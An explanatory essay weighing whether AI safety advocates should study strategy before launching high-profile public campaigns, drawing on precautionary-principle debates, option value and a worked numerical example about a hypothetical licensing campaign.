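# Does the Case for Deliberating Before Acting on AI Safety Prove Too Much?

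## What is the case for deliberating first, and what do critics say is wrong with it?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Some of its work is technical, and some is public and political, such as open letters, bills, campaigns, new institutes and meetings with legislators. Since at least 2017, people in the field have disagreed about when the public work should begin. The deliberation argument, which some of them make, is that high-profile action taken too early risks lasting harm that would outweigh the harm from a delay, so the field should study its strategy first. Critics think the same reasoning would have stopped nearly everything worth doing.

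Suppose a group of five people has enough money for one year and believes that companies may soon build AI systems that nobody can control. The group can afford only one of two options. It could launch a campaign now, with a petition, a television spokesperson and a demand that the government license the largest AI projects. Or it could spend the year finding out whether licensing is the right demand, who would gain from it, and whether the general public is the right audience. The campaign is a high-profile action, meaning one that many people outside the field will notice. The alternative is strategy research, the study of which high-level course best serves a goal, here a safe transition to advanced AI.

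### The argument in steps

The case for spending the year on study runs as follows.

1. A young field has no settled reputation, vocabulary or agenda, so early actions shape it more than later ones will.
2. Some of those effects last. Later actors cannot undo them, or can do so only at high cost.
3. Nobody yet knows whether a given action, such as the licensing campaign, would help or hurt on balance.
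4. Study would reduce that uncertainty.
5. Waiting for the results costs less than a lasting mistake would.

So the group should study first and campaign later, if at all.

Early choices tend to make it harder to change course later, which social scientists call path dependence. Suppose the campaign wins its licensing law, and the law turns out to protect the three largest companies from competition without making anyone safer. The group must then ask legislators to repeal what it has just persuaded them to pass. Or suppose the campaign fails, and viewers associate AI risk with people who embarrassed themselves on television. In both cases, a wiser campaign two years later starts from a worse position than if nobody had campaigned.

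The relevant doubt is whether acting would help or harm. A charity has no reason to hold back just because it cannot tell whether its programme saves ten lives or a hundred, but a campaign that might leave the world worse off does have a reason to wait. Waiting also has what economists call option value, because it keeps open the choice between acting and not acting.

The conclusion depends on whether waiting does less harm than acting too soon. Someone could accept that early steps have lasting effects, that it is unclear whether those effects will be good or bad, and that research would help, and still campaign tomorrow because parliament votes on AI licensing next month.

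### Where the argument comes from

In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but was writing in a personal capacity, made an unusually explicit case for deliberating first. He thought the large questions (how arms races start, how open research should be, whether one AI project or several would dominate) were so entangled that very few people could make progress on them, and that until somebody did, most concrete policy work was on hold. He reported a wide consensus, which he shared, that apart from a few robust recommendations the community should not act or propose concrete policy prematurely. He thought it was still unclear, for example, whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether a country should set up a national AI lab. He expected wrong answers to be hard to reverse,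 because a lobby that has just won a law cannot easily ask for its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

Flynn made few exceptions. He thought governments could fund safety research, commit themselves to a common-good principle and avoid arms races, and he was more tentative about joint research projects between governments. One reader of his draft saw problems with two of these ideas, observing that people can agree that arms races are bad without knowing the best way to prevent one, and that a large new international project might politicise the issue. Meanwhile, Flynn urged people to build skills and get into positions of influence, because there might be little time to act once the opportunity came.

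Flynn later added "No longer endorsed" to the top of the post without giving a reason, so the disavowal is not evidence against any particular premise.

He had described the mood of the field accurately. Earlier the same year Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reported the predominant view that only research was useful for the time being and that even outreach to elites should wait. People told Freitas-Groff that nobody had worked out what to ask governments for, that regulation might restrict conscientious developers and leave AI to careless ones, and that the problem was so far off that working on it was like working on climate change in 1900. Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded, because some goals, such as coordination among the main developers, already seemed within reach, and careful, friendly outreach need not polarise anybody.

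The comparison with 1900 has dated badly. The shortage of policy demands eased more slowly, and how it eased bears on the premise that study reduces uncertainty. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser recalled in 2023 that about two years earlier he had written that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. By then, people had worked on the question for several years without obviously knowing much more than when they began. In 2023 he had twelve goals for the United States that he tentatively thought would help. The uncertainty had shrunk, but Muehlhauser also wrote that much had changed in between, and some of those changes were in the world and would have happened whether or not anybody was studying strategy.

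### How well-meaning people do lasting damage

Flynn said little about the mechanics of harm. The fullest account is 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good on a large scale; Wiblin and Lempel (2018) wrote the original article and the organisation has since revised it. The article lists six routes to accidental harm. For the five campaigners they would look something like this:

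- They make a mistake that more experienced people would have foreseen, for instance by publicising a danger in a way that gives bad actors ideas. Acting alone makes this likelier, since the most optimistic person in a field can launch what everyone else has rejected (the unilateralist's curse).
- They fail in public, and outsiders hold the failure against everyone who works on AI risk.
- They attract money and staff that would otherwise have gone to something better.
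- They fix the field on a poor course which it then finds hard to leave.
- They announce that they are handling public outreach, and a more capable group drops its own plan.
- They add one more organisation for the others to coordinate with, which takes time and strains trust.

80,000 Hours offers its own history as an example of the fourth route. In its early days it promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. It was not confident that this was the best advice, but the idea brought easy publicity. It later said several times that most people should not earn to give, but many people still believe that earning to give is its main recommendation. This is real but modest evidence for path dependence, since the first impression outlasted its correction but did not stop the organisation from carrying on with its work.

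These dangers are worst in what the article calls fragile fields. Such a field has no established reputation or direction. People in it cannot easily tell whether they are succeeding, and experts have not agreed on the problem, so outsiders judge the field by the people involved. Opponents may be waiting to exploit a mistake, or the work may involve sensitive information. Things may also be going better than expected already, which makes a random shock more likely to hurt than to help. 80,000 Hours considers global health fairly safe by comparison and names AI policy and strategy as possibly the riskiest area it recommends. 80,000 Hours' *New article* (2018), which announced the article, attributes fragility to the outsized influence that the first people to work on a neglected problem have over the field's reputation, who else joins, and decisions that may be hard to undo. This implies that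 fields become less fragile as they grow, so a reason for caution in 2018 may be weaker now.

80,000 Hours does not tell readers to do nothing. One of its biggest worries about the article is that it might discourage people from starting valuable projects, and it expects the warning to have the most effect on people who are already cautious and least need it. It also sees a loss when a qualified person spots a gap and then waits for someone better to fill it.

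### The charge

Critics raise a two-part objection to this case. The first part is that the same reasoning would have ruled out every initiative that mattered. Anything large enough to change the course of AI policy is visible, new and uncertain in its effects, and somebody can always describe a way it might do lasting damage. If that is enough to postpone the licensing campaign, it is enough to postpone the next campaign and the one after that. Logicians say that an argument proves too much when its reasoning would equally establish something plainly false or unacceptable.

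In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss Orpheus's decision to visit Washington in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Orpheus first consulted some 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most called the idea important and neglected but found it confusing. Several were in favour, and one fairly prominent person explicitly told Orpheus not to go. Orpheus went anyway, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, and found them curious and short of information. About four of them cared a great deal about extinction risk and could help with legislation.

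Orpheus does not deny that clumsy newcomers can do damage, but complains that the opposite fault, being too "inaction-biased", gets less attention, and that the dominant culture was too dismissive of new policy efforts. We can't judge from this account alone whether the trip succeeded, because staffers are polite to everyone, as Orpheus points out, and harm to a field's reputation might take years to show. Still, anyone who had let the most cautious adviser veto the trip would not have gone.

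The other half of the charge is that other people keep acting while the group deliberates. If the five campaigners spend their year on research, companies go on lobbying, ministries go on writing strategies, and journalists settle on a framing, such as AI as a safety problem or AI as a race between nations. By waiting, the group loses the chance to influence these decisions. One reader made this point to Flynn in 2017. The case for deliberating relies on path dependence, the idea that early choices are hard to reverse. But other people's early choices stick too, so the more firmly someone believes in path dependence, the more they should care who makes those choices.

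Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, makes this criticism most forcefully. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He argues that "we already know enough to act", that companies leave known safety practices unused, and that the main thing missing is political will. He supports more research on open questions such as digital sentience, but he calls further study of risks that people already understand well enough a form of avoidance. A standard worry is that advocacy could make AI policy partisan or lock in flawed regulation. Segerie replies that AI policy is already partisan and the regulatory regime is already flawed.

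That reply isn't enough to support his conclusion, because a partisan issue can become more partisan and a worse law can follow a flawed one. But it does refute the idea that waiting keeps the issue free of partisanship and flawed laws.

Segerie traces his disagreement with Dean Ball mainly to the probability of catastrophe. Ball, a writer on AI policy, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that a bias towards action locks in bad rules. If the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a bad law, but someone who puts the chance at 1% can make the same comparison and decide to wait. Segerie also concedes part of Richard Ngo's objection that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can encourage racing and the founding of new AI companies. He wants funders to support research that could "flip the strategy's sign", because he thinks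 advocates who never test their demands will lock in the wrong ones. But he denies that action should wait for such study.

Part of the disagreement is about what to say rather than when to say it. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, should have been far more explicit about extinction. The bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. On this view, people who act can still lose the chance to frame the issue if they obscure their reasons. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* shares the defenders' worry that premature politics can do lasting harm, but its advice is much the same. It argues that campaigns for AI regulation that leave out extinction risk can make it harder to win laws that would address it. Its remedy is a franker message,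 which a group could deliver this week.

Neither critic makes the whole argument. Orpheus objects to a culture of discouragement, and Segerie objects to how the field divides its effort between research and advocacy. "Proves too much" is a name for their combined objection, not a quotation from either.

### A rule or a comparison

The deliberation argument has two versions, and the force of the charge depends on which one is meant. The strict version is a rule against taking any high-profile action that might do lasting harm until the strategy is clear. Under this rule the five campaigners would stay at home, because their campaign might do lasting harm and the strategy isn't clear. Both things will probably still be true next year. The rule takes no account of what they lose by waiting.

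In the weighted version, the campaigners compare the lasting harm that acting now might do with the drawbacks of waiting. This takes much more work, because they have to estimate how likely and how bad the harm is, how much a year of research would change their minds, and what would happen to the debate without them. They might decide either to act or to wait.

The objection that the reasoning forbids everything applies to deliberating first as a rule. The objection about what is lost while people deliberate also applies to those who believe they are weighing the gains and losses of waiting but have left out the losses. A defender who counts those losses has answered the second objection in principle and can still argue about how large they are.

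The strict version has a basis in what advocates of deliberation have written. Flynn's advice to wait until the overall strategic picture is clear is worded as a rule, though he softens it with exceptions and a warning about a narrow window. One 80,000 Hours article gives both strict and more flexible advice. It first recommends dropping any option that might have a big negative impact, then admits that the options with the most upside often carry the biggest risks and that these cases require more careful reasoning. For actions that could hurt the whole field, it comes close to a veto by advising people to consult informed colleagues and not go ahead if a significant minority expects significant harm. A colleague who merely finds the project pointless does not count towards that minority. By this standard, the one opponent among Orpheus's 10 to 20 advisers would probably not have been enough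 to stop the trip to Washington.

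## What does it take to show that an argument proves too much?

Critics say that a rule of deliberating first would have stopped everything worth doing. A simpler case shows what would follow if they were right. Someone might argue that nobody can reasonably be an atheist, because nobody can disprove the existence of God. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* answers that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, so by the same reasoning nobody could reasonably disbelieve in Bigfoot. Almost everyone thinks that disbelief is reasonable, so something in the reasoning must be wrong.

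The critic here has built a second argument of the same form as the original, but with a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. This method is quick because the critic does not have to find the mistake. But as readers of Slate Star Codex pointed out in the comments, it shows that the original argument has a flaw without showing where, and it relies on an analogy that may be a bad one. One reader objected that people can test reports of Bigfoot by examining hair and footprints, which would not work for a deity. If that difference matters, the comparison with Bigfoot does not refute the theist's argument.

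### Three things the charge can mean

Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, describes at least three faults that people who make this charge may have in mind. One is a false premise, which in the example would be the assumption that people may not disbelieve in anything they cannot disprove. Another is an invalid inference, where the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Someone who leaves out the assumption and goes straight from "nobody can disprove it" to "nobody may disbelieve it" makes this mistake. Or the critic may mean only that the argument is inconclusive, because its premises give the conclusion some support but not enough to settle the matter.

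Applied to the licensing campaign, the strict version of the deliberation argument looks like this:

1. Nobody should take a high-profile action that might do lasting harm until the strategy is clear.
2. The licensing campaign is a high-profile action that might do lasting harm.
3. The strategy is not clear.
4. So nobody should launch the licensing campaign.

The conclusion follows, and the second and third lines are hard to deny. If an argument of this form has an unacceptable conclusion, we therefore have to reject the rule in the first line. So the charge against the strict version is that its first premise is false.

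Critics can fault the weighted version only for being inconclusive. This objection is weak, because people who offer possible harm as one consideration among several do not claim that it settles the question.

The five-step argument for deliberating first also has a gap in its logic. Its last premise is that waiting is less bad than a lasting mistake, which isn't enough to show that waiting is worthwhile. A house fire costs more than a year's insurance, but whether the insurance is worth buying depends on how likely the fire is. To close the gap, a defender has to add the probability of the mistake, which turns the argument into the weighted version.

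### What a successful charge leaves open

Even if the critics are right that the rule is false, they haven't shown that the five campaigners should campaign. *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes Gary Drescher's distinction between invalidating an argument, by finding a false premise or a bad step in it, and countering it, by arguing for the opposite conclusion. Invalidating an argument only removes one reason for believing its conclusion, which may be true for other reasons. When the critics complain about what is lost while people deliberate, they are trying to counter the argument, and they need separate evidence for that.

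A defender can also accept the supposedly absurd result. *One Man's Modus Ponens* takes its title from a philosophers' saying that when a valid argument has a surprising conclusion, one person accepts the conclusion while another rejects a premise. If critics object that the rule would have forbidden every well-known AI safety initiative, a defender might answer that the field would have been better off without them. The critics then have to show that those initiatives did some good. Their case would be stronger if they could show that the rule contradicts itself, since nobody can accept a contradiction.

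### Doing nothing can do lasting harm too

The rule exists because some harms last, and people who cannot tell whether they are about to cause one should hold back. But the same reason applies to staying silent. While the five campaigners do their research, parliament may pass a licensing law that suits the largest companies, and the law may stay in force for decades. The group cannot tell in advance whether its silence will lead to this. The reasoning therefore counts against both speaking and staying silent, though the group has to do one or the other.

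A defender can reply that the rule covers only high-profile actions, and that keeping quiet isn't one. This makes the rule consistent as worded, but it doesn't explain why a lasting harm should count if the group causes it by campaigning and not if the group could have prevented it by campaigning.

The rule's wording also covers more than its supporters would want. An institute for strategy research would be a new organisation that outsiders will notice, and it might do lasting harm by committing the field to a poor agenda. Taken literally, the rule therefore forbids anyone to found the institute until the strategy is clear, even though the institute's purpose is to clarify it.

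Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the same criticism of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against possible harms before anyone has proved they are real. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) discusses a strong form of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein objects that this form "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", which he thinks is a more serious problem than the ruinous expense that many people object to.

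His examples show how this happens. Requiring years of testing for new drugs protects some patients from dangerous drugs but keeps useful ones from others. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also carcinogenic. In each case, both regulating and failing to regulate carry the kind of risk that the principle is supposed to prevent.

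Sunstein also argues that so many people still find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Both habits could affect a group deciding whether to campaign. A disastrous television interview is much easier to imagine than a law the group might have improved by speaking up, and colleagues would remember who gave the interview.

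Sunstein's point applies to AI in another way. Someone who applies strong precaution to AI companies will want a campaign to restrain them, and someone who applies it to the campaigners will want them to keep quiet.

### How defenders of precaution reply

Many defenders of precaution think Sunstein attacked a principle that hardly anyone holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Alan Randall's reply that Sunstein tacitly assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases one choice carried most of the danger.

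This is a good reply on behalf of environmental regulation, but it helps less with AI campaigns, because there the severe dangers are on both sides. Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle shows the difficulty. He recommends choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin, but only when four conditions hold:

- The people deciding have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
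- They care relatively little about any gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject could turn out unacceptably badly.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Gardiner thinks maximin is a good fit for buying insurance. Waiting to campaign doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, so maximin fits it poorly. By the AI safety field's own account, the worst outcome of waiting is that uncontrolled AI kills everyone. A bad campaign has the same worst outcome, so maximin gives the group no reason to prefer waiting.

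Daniel Steel's version is even less useful to someone who wants to wait. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel starts from the requirement that uncertainty not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. People who accept this requirement and consider AI a serious threat cannot put off acting merely because the strategy is unclear.

Noah Sachs (2011), a law professor, defends a strong form of the precautionary principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* by treating it as a burden of proof. He proposes that the law should regulate a product or activity that poses a serious threat unless the company behind it shows that the risk is acceptable. American drug approval already works like this, and new drugs still reach patients.

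A similar rule for AI campaigns would require the five campaigners to show informed colleagues that they had looked for ways they might do lasting damage and had dealt with any they found. This is the best available repair of the strict version. It is coherent, since it allows some actions and also allows doing nothing, and it is close to 80,000 Hours' advice to consult colleagues and respect the objections of a significant minority.

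The comparison with drug regulation still has problems. Sachs puts the burden on manufacturers because they create the risk and because the burden gives them an incentive to study it. Those reasons fit the companies that build AI systems much better than they fit the people campaigning to restrain them. A drug company also knows which agency will judge its evidence, while the campaigners have no such agency and a sceptical colleague can always ask them for one more study.

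Sachs also warns of "paralysis by analysis". The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it, and the courts also required the agency to analyse the costs and benefits of a range of alternatives. Sachs wrote in 2011 that, under these rules, the agency had not got even asbestos off the market. He considers the Act the least effective American environmental law on toxic risks, and also the one most committed to weighing costs and benefits. His defence of precaution therefore includes a good example of how demanding more study can do damage.

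### Is it easier to do harm than good?

To keep the strict version, a defender needs a reason to give more weight to harm from acting than to an equally large benefit that the group loses by waiting. This asymmetry premise could be a moral claim or a factual claim about AI policy.

Many moral philosophers accept something like the moral claim. They think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) describes what follows from these views if we can't predict the future. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. Some of them then conceive a child at a slightly different moment, so a different person is born. That person will cause some road accidents and prevent others, and so will their descendants. Over time the trip probably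 leads to many deaths and saves many lives, and nobody can predict which number will be larger. If the deaths count for more than the lives saved, people should stay at home and do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd, and they use it to challenge the moral views that lead to it. They suggest that the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, which would require a lot of the five campaigners.

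The cases differ, because campaigners can foresee some of the damage they might do. But the comparison shows that the reasoning behind the strict version of the rule counts against silence as well as speech, unless it includes the moral claim. With that claim, the reasoning favours silence for as long as the uncertainty lasts, which may be forever.

The factual claim would be that well-meant action in AI policy tends to do more harm than good, or at least that the harms tend to be larger than the benefits. Carrick Flynn thought mistakes would be hard to reverse, and 80,000 Hours has described how people make them. Neither point shows that the harms are larger than the benefits cautious people give up, and a comparison of the two that others could check is hard to find.

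Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that it would favour caution. When someone asked him to imagine that his own research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future, he could think of several explanations, such as that he had crowded out better researchers or made irresponsible projects look respectable. But he thought that people in his community often greatly overestimate the importance of such dangers. He was sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity, where it seems easier to make things worse than better. In AI, policy and gathering knowledge, he saw little chance that the foreseeable side effects would matter much, unless the project was predictably pointless to begin with. He thought the bigger worry for people who seriously try to do good is usually that their work will make no difference.

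Biosecurity might be special because a single publication could give everyone instructions for making a dangerous virus, and its author could not take it back. Few publications could do as much good as that one could do harm. A meeting with a legislator does not carry this kind of risk.

Christiano gave his judgement without figures. He made an exception for people who are trying to gain political power or influence, or to undermine other people's plans, for whom he thinks the numbers look different. A national campaign to license AI companies seeks influence and would interfere with the companies' plans, so his view supports quiet policy work more clearly than it supports the television campaign. The other person in the discussion added that AI research began with people who wanted to make something useful and might still end very badly, which is a reason to keep looking out for large harms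 from AI research.

### A check for status quo bias

If nobody has established the asymmetry premise, its appeal may come from a preference for leaving things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check for this, using a safe technology for raising human intelligence as their main example. Most people who think higher intelligence would have bad consequences overall would presumably say the same about lower intelligence. They then have to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it, which would be a remarkable coincidence. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect that they favour the present level only because it is the present one.

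The same test applies to the amount of high-profile campaigning on AI safety. Suppose a defender of deliberation thinks more campaigning would do lasting harm. If they also think less would be better, and want existing campaigns to wind down, the test gives no reason to suspect bias. If they would also regret a reduction, they need to explain why the present amount, which nobody planned, is about right.

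One possible explanation is that change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord address this by adding a second step to the test. They imagine that a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence, and people use a permanent gene therapy to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and intelligence begins to rise above its original level. Hardly anyone would want to put the poison back, which suggests that higher intelligence itself was not the problem.

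In a similar hypothetical about AI safety, a large donor withdraws, so half the existing campaigns close and other donors pay for replacements. Then the first donor returns and the old campaigns reopen, which leaves more campaigning than at the start. A defender of deliberating first who would not pay to shut any of it down has to explain what was wrong with having more in the first place.

Another possible explanation is that a change in either direction is risky. But Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change are greater than the expected gains. A defender who gives this explanation would have to show that the expected losses are greater.

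The test has limits in this debate. Campaigns differ in kind as well as in number, so a defender of deliberation may reasonably want fewer television appearances and more private briefings. Someone who wants to wait a year for the results of a study has a reason unrelated to bias. And AI policy keeps changing while a group waits, so waiting does not preserve the status quo. Because of the test, defenders cannot just assume that the present amount of campaigning is the safe choice, but the test does not show that they are biased.

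### Too much or too little

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes "the dilemma objection", that the principle is vacuous if weak and self-refuting if strong. Defenders of the deliberation argument face much the same choice. The strict version gives the five campaigners a clear instruction, but the reason behind it counts equally against waiting, unless its defenders add an asymmetry between acting and waiting that nobody has established. The weighted version avoids this problem by allowing either answer.

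The weighted version is so weak that hardly anyone disagrees with it. Even Orpheus and Segerie, who both concede that careless advocacy can do damage, could accept it without changing what they do. Sunstein similarly says that weak precautionary principles state a truism.

He adds that a truism can be worth stating. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it is certain to be a problem. Steel's stronger defence, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a weak principle can still rule out certain ways of deciding. The weighted version does too, since it rules out launching a campaign without asking what lasting harm it might do, or postponing one without asking what would be lost by waiting.

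The five campaigners would still not know what to do. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, while stronger evidence might justify warnings or legal controls. Randall adds that a precaution needs less evidence if it is likely to produce new information. On this approach, a vague worry about the campaign might justify a month of consultation or a trial in one town, but the group would need a specific, well-supported worry to give up the whole year. The weighted version requires the group to weigh the harm against what would be lost by waiting but doesn't help it estimate either, and people whose estimates differ may reach opposite conclusions.

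## When is waiting worth more than acting?

The five campaigners can make the weighted version precise by putting numbers into it. Their estimates will be guesses, but a calculation shows which estimates matter most.

### Option value and reversibility

The main ideas come from *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (Schubert and Garfinkel, 2017), which was written for effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do as much good as they can. The paper discusses steps that are easier to take than to reverse, such as allying with a political party, growing large, or giving up a reputation for honesty.

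The option value of a choice is "the expected value of having this choice available". For example, someone who may never visit Sequoia National Park can still have a selfish reason to support a tax for its upkeep, because they might want to go one day.

They define the reversibility of a move from A to B as the inverse of the direct cost of getting back to A. If nobody can get back, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. For returning a built-up Sequoia to nature, it includes demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals, but not the lost tax revenue from the businesses there. For the campaigners, the direct cost of going back might be the effort of getting a bad licensing law repealed.

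Schubert and Garfinkel list five fundamental considerations for a movement that is thinking about a new course:

- The core expected value is what the new course is worth if the movement never leaves it. If this is large enough, even an irreversible step can be right.
- Low reversibility normally counts against the step.
- So does a high direct cost of making the change, which includes any supporters whom the change drives away.
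- Uncertainty about the core expected value makes it more useful to have a way back.
- Uncertainty about the reversibility and the direct cost is a further reason to wait for better estimates.

They also concede that reversibility is sometimes useless. Being able to reverse a decision doesn't help a movement that already knows what each option is worth, or one that can never learn more and so would never find a reason to change its mind. So not knowing whether the licensing campaign would help is not enough to justify waiting. A defender of deliberation also has to argue that the group will know more later.

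Economists were studying the value of waiting before effective altruism existed. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. The wilderness cannot be recovered once it is built on, but a developer who waits can still build next year. If better information is coming, it can be better to wait even when the project looks worthwhile on present evidence. *Option value an introductory guide* explains that cost-benefit analysts use option value to measure what such a delay is worth.

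This result does not require aversion to risk, and a unit of harm counts the same as a unit of benefit. The case for caution comes from the prospect of learning something, so the weighted version does not need the asymmetry premise that the strict version needed.

The argument for waiting works only if the developer can build later on roughly the same terms. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* includes this assumption in its summary of the usual argument, which is that a group should hold off for now if an action is irreversible and the group can still take it later.

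### A worked example

Suppose the licensing campaign is worth +10 if it goes well and −20 if it goes badly, and that the chances are 0.7 and 0.3. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The expected value of campaigning now is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 6 = 1.

On present evidence, then, the group should narrowly prefer campaigning to never campaigning at all. But it could first spend a year on a study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and campaign only if the study is favourable. There are four possibilities:

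- The campaign would go well and the study approves it (probability 0.56). The group gains 10.
- The campaign would go well but the study rejects it (0.14). The group gains nothing.
- The campaign would go badly but the study approves it (0.06). The group loses 20.
- The campaign would go badly and the study rejects it (0.24). The group loses nothing.

The expected value is now 5.6 − 1.2 = 4.4. Because of the study, the group misses some good campaigns, but it also avoids most of the bad ones, and running a bad campaign loses more value than missing a good one.

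A campaign that starts a year late may achieve less. If the delay reduces every payoff, good or bad, to 80% of its size, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4.4 = 3.52, which is 2.52 more than campaigning now. The group should therefore wait unless it would lose more than 2.52 during the year because other people shape the debate, the laws and the institutions. This loss is separate from the 20% reduction, which covers only the campaign's weaker effect, and the group must not count the same loss twice.

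The advantage of waiting in this example depends on how much of the harm from a failed campaign can be undone. If the group could undo half of that harm, failure would mean a loss of 10 instead of 20. Campaigning now would then be worth 7 − 3 = 4. Waiting would be worth 0.8 × (5.6 − 0.6), which is also 4, so any loss during the wait would make campaigning now the better choice. Waiting would lose its advantage even though the study is as good as before and the campaign is as likely to fail.

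A weaker study has almost as large an effect. If the study is right only 60% of the time and the harm is permanent, waiting is worth 0.8 × (4.2 − 2.4) = 1.44, and acting is better if the interim loss exceeds 0.44.

| Harm of a failed campaign | Study is right | Acting now | Waiting, before interim cost | Interim cost above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All permanent | 80% | 1 | 3.52 | 2.52 |
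| All permanent | 60% | 1 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| All permanent | 50% | 1 | 0.80 | Acting wins anyway |
| Half can be undone | 80% | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Half can be undone | 60% | 4 | 3.20 | Acting wins anyway |

The group learns nothing from a study that is right half the time, so waiting for it only delays the start. This is the situation in Schubert and Garfinkel's concession. If the harm is permanent and nothing is lost during the wait, waiting is better than acting only when the study is right more than about 56% of the time.

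In the last row, the study provides some information, but not enough to change the group's decision. Even after an unfavourable report, the expected gain from campaigning would be larger than the expected loss, so the group would campaign either way and has no reason to wait for the report.

For other numbers, let p be the chance that the campaign goes well, G the gain if it does and H the harm if it does not. Let q be the chance that the study is right, d the share of the payoff that survives the delay, and c the interim cost. Then, for a group that follows the study's advice,

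acting now = pG − (1 − p)H

waiting = d × [pqG − (1 − p)(1 − q)H] − c.

People who disagree only about p, the chance of success, can reach opposite conclusions. When harm is permanent and the study is the better one, someone who puts p at 0.6 thinks campaigning now is worth −2 and waiting is worth 2.56. Someone who puts p at 0.9 thinks campaigning now is worth 7. This person would go ahead even after an unfavourable report, so they value waiting at only 80% of 7, or 5.6.

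The case where half the harm can be undone also depends on an unstated assumption that the group will notice the campaign is going badly and be willing to stop it. People who have staked their reputations on a campaign may be slow to notice or to stop.

### How much would a year of study teach?

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson make the case for expecting a lot, writing for Convergence, which does strategy research on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future). They separate strategy from tactics, which is about how to carry out a plan once somebody has chosen it. Whether to demand licensing is a strategic question, and which legislators to approach first is a tactical one. They argue that people who skip the strategy still act on some theory, but usually a crude one, such as that anyone who finds something important should try to persuade influential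 people of it.

One argument for deliberating first is that when a field doesn't know which actions help and which do harm, there must be valuable information to gain from research. Earlier research of this kind led people to realise that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Acting also produces information, but it is a risky way to get it. A group that approaches the wrong policymakers, or the right ones clumsily, could make governments less likely to take the subject seriously.

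Rozendal and colleagues expect the returns to strategy research on existential risk to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the questions are vague and tangled. It speeds up as answers lead to further good questions, then slows again when the remaining questions are very hard or need information nobody has yet. They thought the research was at a stage where more of it would yield high returns.

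One reader thought this research was much further along. Many important considerations were still undiscovered, in this reader's view, but researchers at their desks had found nearly all of the ones they could reliably find. The reader also argued that if more of this research were so valuable, it should be easier to name useful results from the previous five years. The authors agreed that the two sides really did predict different things, and hoped to prove the reader wrong. Muehlhauser recalls that before 2023 people worked on policy goals without obviously learning much, which fits the reader's view better than the authors'.

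A reader of Flynn's 2017 essay argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people may learn how such complex organisations work mainly from experience. The reader, who knew the medical establishment from the inside, wrote that if ten clever outsiders drew up hypotheses about it, someone with years of experience could show in minutes that the hypotheses were nonsense. On this view, people who want to understand AI policy should spend the time working in or with the relevant institutions on less important issues.

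These readers think a year of desk research is closer to the worked example's 60% study than to its 80% one. It's hard to say who is right, because if the group drops a campaign based on a study's findings, nobody finds out how the campaign would have gone.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Another criticism of Rozendal and colleagues was that some contact with institutions, such as interviewing officials or taking a job in government, is both safe and informative. They agreed, and said they should have warned against trying to change a system without understanding it, rather than against interacting with it. They had also noted that work on near- and medium-term AI policy would teach people something with much less risk of long-term harm.

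People still disagree about whether a group can learn what it needs to know without asking anybody for anything. For example, Orpheus's meetings with congressional staff could not show how a legislator would vote on a licensing bill, because somebody has to propose a bill to find that out.

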